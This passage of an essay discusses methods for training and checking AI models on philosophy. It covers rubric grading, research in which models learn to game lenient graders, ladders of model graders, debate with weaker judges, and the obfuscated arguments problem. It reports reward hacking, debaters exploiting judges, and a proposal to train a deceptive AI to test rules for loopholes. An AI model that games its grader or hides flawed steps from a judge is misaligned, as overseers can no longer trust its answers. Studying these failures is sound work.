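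*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sum with a statistical model that treats the whole pattern of passes and failures as evidence about a single underlying quality. This method scored 1.7 points higher than a standard training method across four sets of tests, mostly medical and scientific. In philosophy, fitting this model might show that clarity is weak evidence that a critique succeeds. But the model assumes that meeting a criterion always points towards higher quality. Mentioning many objections can improve a survey of the free will debate but ruin a critique of one argument.

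A model can also learn to satisfy the grader without giving better answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong grading model. At regular intervals, they measured the share of newly credited criteria for which a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected the credit. This share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 28% with the strong one. On an independent medical test, the model trained with the weak grader peaked partway through training and then lost a quarter of its gains.

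The graders mistakenly gave full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, read in claims that the answers never made, and accepted statements that were merely on the right topic.

We can roughly compare the weak grader with a judge of philosophy. Before training, the grader wrongly accepted, by the standard of the panel's majority, about 10% of all the criteria it checked in medicine and 20% in science. In the Counterexample Game, Opus 4.5 accepted what a person had rejected in 32% of comparisons, though people also disagreed with each other. Even so, a model training against a judge that lenient would probably learn to exploit it.

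A better grader can't make up for a bad rubric. Even with the strong grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges who didn't preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The definitions in the Counterexample Game changed in much the same way.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They show the model the rubric, have it write some answers, and compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric in view. Training normally narrows this gap. When the gap stops narrowing, the model has stopped learning to meet the rubric, though the weak grader's scores may keep rising. In all four main training runs, the measure correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97. A philosophy project could use it to decide when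 to stop training. But the panel used the same rubric, so we can't use the measure to check whether the rubric describes good philosophy.

### Grading up a ladder

If people can recognise philosophy somewhat better than their own, they may only need to start the process. Bentham's Bulldog proposes the following ladder:

1. Human philosophers design tests and grade models on the quality of their reasoning, not on whether they reach the right conclusions.
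2. Developers use the grades to produce models that are somewhat better at philosophy than most human philosophers.
3. Those models grade the next generation, which grades the one after it, and so on.

A sufficiently bad conclusion can still count against a model. A model that concludes the Earth is flat has probably reasoned badly.

The ladder works only if graders at every rung can recognise work better than their own. A reader who commented on the essay at Forethought didn't find this at all obvious. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Bentham's Bulldog for Forethought, was also sceptical that repeated self-evaluation works as well as the plan requires. Bentham's Bulldog replies that the pattern holds in other fields and seems to hold in philosophy, so it would be a little surprising if it stopped at some level.

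Small errors can compound even if the pattern holds. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that each rung preserves 95% of the standard it inherits from the rung below. After ten rungs, the share of the human philosophers' standard that remains is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

After ten rungs, about 90% remains if each rung preserves 99%, but only about 35% if each preserves 90%. The model at the top might be far cleverer than the philosophers at the bottom but work to a standard they only partly share.

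Real errors may be less harmful than this, because some will cancel out. They may also be worse, since each generation is trained to satisfy the grader below it and will tend to exploit that grader's mistakes, as the medical models did. Every few generations, human philosophers could grade a sample of answers by the original standard. This would catch some of the drift, but only on arguments they can still follow.

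There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that checking is always easier. A forum participant gave the example of chess, where confirming that a move is best is no easier than finding it. Judging a philosophical argument might be similar if the argument succeeds only when there is a reply to every objection, including objections to the replies. Another participant answered that the useful knowledge people have accumulated is nearly always easier to check than it was to find, and that neither people nor AIs should base decisions on an endless exchange of objections. If that is right, the ladder can still work for arguments that end up short enough to check, but it may be no help with disputes like the one over Newcomb's problem.

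### Trusting methods that work elsewhere

Carl Shulman, who studies how advanced AI could change society, suggested in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that researchers write rules of reasoning in plain language and train models to follow them. One rule might be to ask whether you would draw the same conclusion if the political sides were reversed. Another might be to state your hypothesis before you look at the data. Researchers would measure which rules make models most accurate on questions whose answers can be checked, then have models apply those rules to philosophy.

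The "Carl plan", as Bentham's Bulldog calls it, would start with several superintelligent systems that have different "epistemic constitutions". One might give more weight to intuitions, for example, and another to simple theories. The system that does best in maths, science and forecasting would then answer philosophical questions. People could also combine the views of several successful systems to limit the influence of any one system's quirks.

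Shulman wants the rules to be as few and simple as possible, because a huge rulebook could just list the desired answers. He would also train an AI to deceive people while obeying the rules. If it succeeds, the rules have a loophole.

Shulman gives Registered Reports as an example of how simple rules can have large effects. In this format, a journal accepts a study based on its plan and commits to publishing the outcome. He says that only about half of the studies in prestigious journals may replicate, while Registered Reports replicate about as often as their statistics imply.

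The plan depends on good reasoning carrying over from questions we can check to questions we can't, and the evidence on this is mixed. Models that are stronger overall usually do better at ranking philosophical critiques, as we would expect if skill transfers. But the training behind "thinking", which greatly improves maths, gave no consistent gain in judging arguments. The second finding matters more here because Shulman would compare ways of reasoning, and at least one that works very well on checkable problems seems to add little in philosophy.

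A direct test would be to train copies of one model to follow different rules, rank the copies by their forecasting accuracy, and check whether experts rank their philosophical arguments in the same order. If the two rankings were uncorrelated, there would be little reason to trust the copy that forecasts best on a question like free will. The experts could misjudge the arguments, but a match between the two rankings would be hard to explain by their mistakes alone.

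Even a good result might not settle the most important choices. Two systems might forecast equally well even though one gives great weight to intuitions about particular moral cases and the other gives more weight to general principles. That difference may determine most of what they conclude about ethics, but their forecasting scores would give no reason to prefer either system.

The outcome could be worse if selecting systems by their scores did influence which intuitions they trust. Everyday intuition does badly in modern physics, so the selection might favour systems that distrust intuition in general. Such a system might discard the intuition that torturing people for fun is wrong, which most of us consider far better evidence than our intuitions about subatomic particles. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that ethics may require the right starting intuitions and that good reasoning might not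 supply them. A superintelligent system might at least be free of some common biases, such as our tendency to neglect the scale of a problem because we can't picture it.

Bentham's Bulldog also thinks that if this plan fails, it is hard to see what could assure us that an AI has found the right answers. A commenter at Forethought disagreed, arguing that if we know ethics differs from forecasting in some relevant way, we can adjust for the difference, and that we can ask whether a system's rules seem reasonable in their own right. Someone replied that developers could also test the systems on philosophical questions where we are confident of the answer. The commenter thought this would be an improvement but wouldn't settle how to decide which answers are right.

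Shulman suggests a further check that is closer to philosophy than ordinary maths or forecasting are. Developers could ask whether a system would have predicted quantum mechanics from the evidence available in 1900. We now know the answer, but a reasoner in 1900 had no decisive evidence for it. Developers would have to exclude all later material from the system's training data, because a model trained on a physics textbook can just repeat it.

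The plan looks most promising where moral disputes contain factual claims or bad logic. Shulman mentions people who wanted to ban women from a profession because women didn't want to enter it. If that had been true, the ban would have been unnecessary. A system that reasons well about checkable questions should catch such a mistake, and we can see that the system is right without a theory of ethics.

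### Consistency and convergence

Consistency checks can catch a mistake even when no judge knows the right answer, so they are useful for testing a model. Training on them is riskier, because a model with bad starting points could become coherent and still be wrong.

Agreement between separately trained models could be stronger evidence. Shulman imagines computer scientists on the left and the right each training their own model for predictive accuracy, then looking inside it for its concept of what is actually happening. If all the models gave the same answer, even someone who couldn't follow the details would have a reason to believe it, just as agreement among scientists of many religions is a reason to believe what they say about when the dinosaurs lived. Bentham's Bulldog would apply this to philosophy and trust models on the questions where they converge.

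As with a panel of judges, agreement proves less if the models could have made the same mistake. Suppose that five models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time. If their errors are independent and all five agree, the chance that they are right is

0.7⁵ / (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵) ≈ 0.99

Now suppose that half of the time all five repeat an answer from the same source, which is also right 70% of the time, and otherwise reason independently. The chance that a unanimous answer is right becomes

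(0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7⁵) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7⁵ + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3⁵) ≈ 0.74

In that case, five models that agree are barely better evidence than one. These numbers are invented, but current models do learn from much of the same text, and developers fine-tune them in similar ways. That may be why models from different companies gave the same answers to Newcomb's problem and Sleeping Beauty.

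Agreement would mean more if the models had learned from different texts. For example, researchers could train several models on separate collections of writing from before logical positivism, explain the theory to them, and see whether they notice that it fails its own test. If most of them did, copying from later critics could not explain the agreement. But leaving out that much text would produce much weaker models, so a failure would be weak evidence about the strong models people want to use.

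Bentham's Bulldog also suggests combining methods. If a ladder of graders and a system chosen for its forecasting reached the same view about population ethics, that would be more convincing than agreement between two ladders, because the two methods have different weaknesses. However, both would probably start from models with similar pretraining.

### Debate and obfuscated arguments

In AI debate, proposed in 2018, two equally capable models defend opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Each model is meant to point out flaws in the other's case that the judge would miss alone. For instance, Opus 4 might not have praised the bad critique about Aunt Dahlia if another model had argued that reporting a belief is different from sharing it. Developers can use a debate to test an answer, or train models to argue better by rewarding the winner.

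*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three turns each, with at most 100 words per turn. Reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer, whether right or wrong, accuracy did not improve.

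This is encouraging, but even after the debate the judges did only modestly better than the 50% they would have scored by guessing. They started below 50% partly because Carro and colleagues deliberately included many people with false beliefs about the general topic, to test whether debate can correct such beliefs. We would want debate to do the same in philosophy.

Weaker models gained less from debate as judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. Adding more model judges didn't significantly help. We therefore can't assume that debate will correct the mistakes of a ladder of model graders.

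Groups of human judges did better, reaching 65.3% with a weighted vote. But discussion among similar judges could lower accuracy. Minorities with the right answer abandoned it more often than minorities with the wrong answer switched to the right one, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. In more diverse groups, the effect reversed. If the same holds for philosophy, a panel of judges from different schools should be safer than one from a single department.

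Results from training with debate are also mixed. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which training with a weaker judge improved mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. In another study, debate training reduced such exploitation compared with a standard method. A third found that debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. We would have to assume this about debaters in philosophy, because we can't check it there as we can in maths.

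All these results concern questions with correct answers or at least an accepted standard. A further problem, known as the obfuscated arguments problem, may be especially serious in philosophy. A dishonest debater can break a simple question into many difficult subclaims, and the opponent may know that the conclusion is false without being able to find the bad step. Suppose a model argues in 100 steps that a perfect copy of a person must be that person, and one step uses "same" in two senses. An opponent who can't tell which step is faulty has a 1% chance of attacking the right one. If the opponent attacks any other step, that step holds up, and the judge concludes that the whole argument does too.

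*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes the rules so that the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. A "prover" divides the question into subclaims, and an "estimator" gives each one a probability. The prover then challenges one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. In our example, the estimator could give each of the 100 steps a probability of 99%. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is about 37%, so the estimator can give the conclusion a low probability without singling out a step.

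*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) summarises the theoretical result that an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as a dishonest opponent, provided that certain stability assumptions hold. Roughly, an argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims don't overturn the conclusion. An honest estimator can still defeat an unstable argument that is wrong, but an honest prover may be unable to win with one that is right.

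Many long philosophical arguments look unstable, in that a small change in the probabilities of their premises can change the verdict. If ten independent premises are each 95% likely, the chance that all are true is about 60%. At 93% each, it falls to 48%, and the argument no longer makes its conclusion more likely than not. Few philosophers could say whether a premise about personal identity deserves 95% or 93%. So this kind of debate would probably be better at protecting a judge from bad philosophical arguments than at getting good ones accepted.

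A debate also has to end with something the judge can assess. In maths this might be a single line of algebra, but in philosophy it may be an intuition that the whole disagreement depends on, such as one about whether the contents of a closed box are already settled in the sense that matters. Debate could still help by showing the judge where the disagreement lies, even if the judge can't settle it.

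### Making philosophy useful for another goal

People got their philosophical ability as a by-product of evolution, and developers might get a similar result by training a model in an environment where good philosophy helps it achieve another goal. They could then score the model on whether it reached that goal, so nobody would have to judge its philosophy.

The forum commenter who listed this idea did not know what such an environment would look like. One candidate is a trading game in which agents sign contracts and then face situations that the contracts don't cover. An agent that extends a vague term such as "reasonable effort" in ways that others accept should find more partners and earn more. This resembles Carlsmith's live cases, and a program can measure each agent's earnings. But the game rewards whatever the other agents accept, so it might teach agents to persuade others or to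 write contracts with gaps they can exploit.

Even if a model learned to extend concepts well, it would have learned to do so for profit. If asked whether it is wrong to break a promise to someone who has died, it might still write a bland survey of the literature. Developers would have to draw the ability out and find a way to tell whether they had succeeded.

Dai found the idea interesting, if it proved feasible and safe. He suggested training AIs in a variety of environments, seeing which ones end up doing something like philosophy, and looking for patterns. That might teach us something about both philosophy and AI. The approach also fits his wish to keep plausibility as a test, though someone would still have to recognise philosophy in behaviour that might look nothing like an essay.

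A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* gives some support for the approach. The commenter thinks that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality, and that good philosophy should make a person more effective. Dai asked which philosophical questions anyone had clarified this way. The commenter replied that founding a company, debating people and building technology had cleared up a lot of confusion, including about the commenter's own values. This is one person's impression, and it is more plausible for practical questions than for questions like the nature of time.

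### Understanding philosophy first

Dai's preferred remedy is metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how people make progress in it. The most modest version might identify what philosophical problems have in common besides our lack of good methods for them, or find an explicit method for some of them. The most ambitious version would explain the general method by which people seem to make slow progress even on questions they can barely state at first.

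Dai thinks philosophy needs this more than maths or science does. Mathematicians have axiomatic set theory, which states the basic assumptions from which they can derive nearly all their results. Scientists have Solomonoff induction, an idealised procedure that considers every hypothesis a computer could represent, favours the simpler ones and updates on the evidence. Nobody can run it in full, and Dai considers both theories incomplete, but he sees nothing comparable for philosophy. With such a theory, developers would know better what to reward, and Dai would have his independent reason to trust a model.

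The philosopher Timothy Williamson, by contrast, regards philosophy as a science that differs from the others no more than they differ from one another. If he is right, the training that makes models good scientists may also make them good philosophers, and there is less need for a special theory. A forum participant who leaned towards this view still worried that philosophy could fall behind, since even a small difference in pace would add up during very rapid progress.

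Others thought that calling philosophy a science doesn't answer Dai. An AI that decides quantum mechanics is false will soon fail at something, whereas an AI with a mistaken moral view may never fail at anything because of it. This seems the more relevant difference, since most methods for training and testing models rely on mistakes having visible consequences.

Metaphilosophy may also be too broad a subject to guide anyone. The commenter who recommended founding a company wrote that thinking hard enough about any problem leads to metaphilosophy, and that a category that contains everything is usually a sign of confusion. Dai's slow progress gives this worry some support. He took up metaphilosophy at about 35, and at 45 he wrote that he wasn't making much progress on it alone.

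Dai thinks there may be no right way to do philosophy, and wishes more people would study this possibility. Another reader argued that the lack of a right way would make the work more urgent, because people couldn't rely on a smarter AI to discover one and so should decide which ways they endorse before they hand over the questions.

Metaphilosophy could be useful long before it is complete. Cooper and colleagues' definition of centrality is a small piece of philosophical method, but it is explicit enough for two people to apply it separately and compare their scores. An equally explicit account of when to reject an intuition in favor of a principle would help much more, because it would cover cases that can't be settled using Shulman's checkable questions. Philosophers have long disagreed about when to do this.
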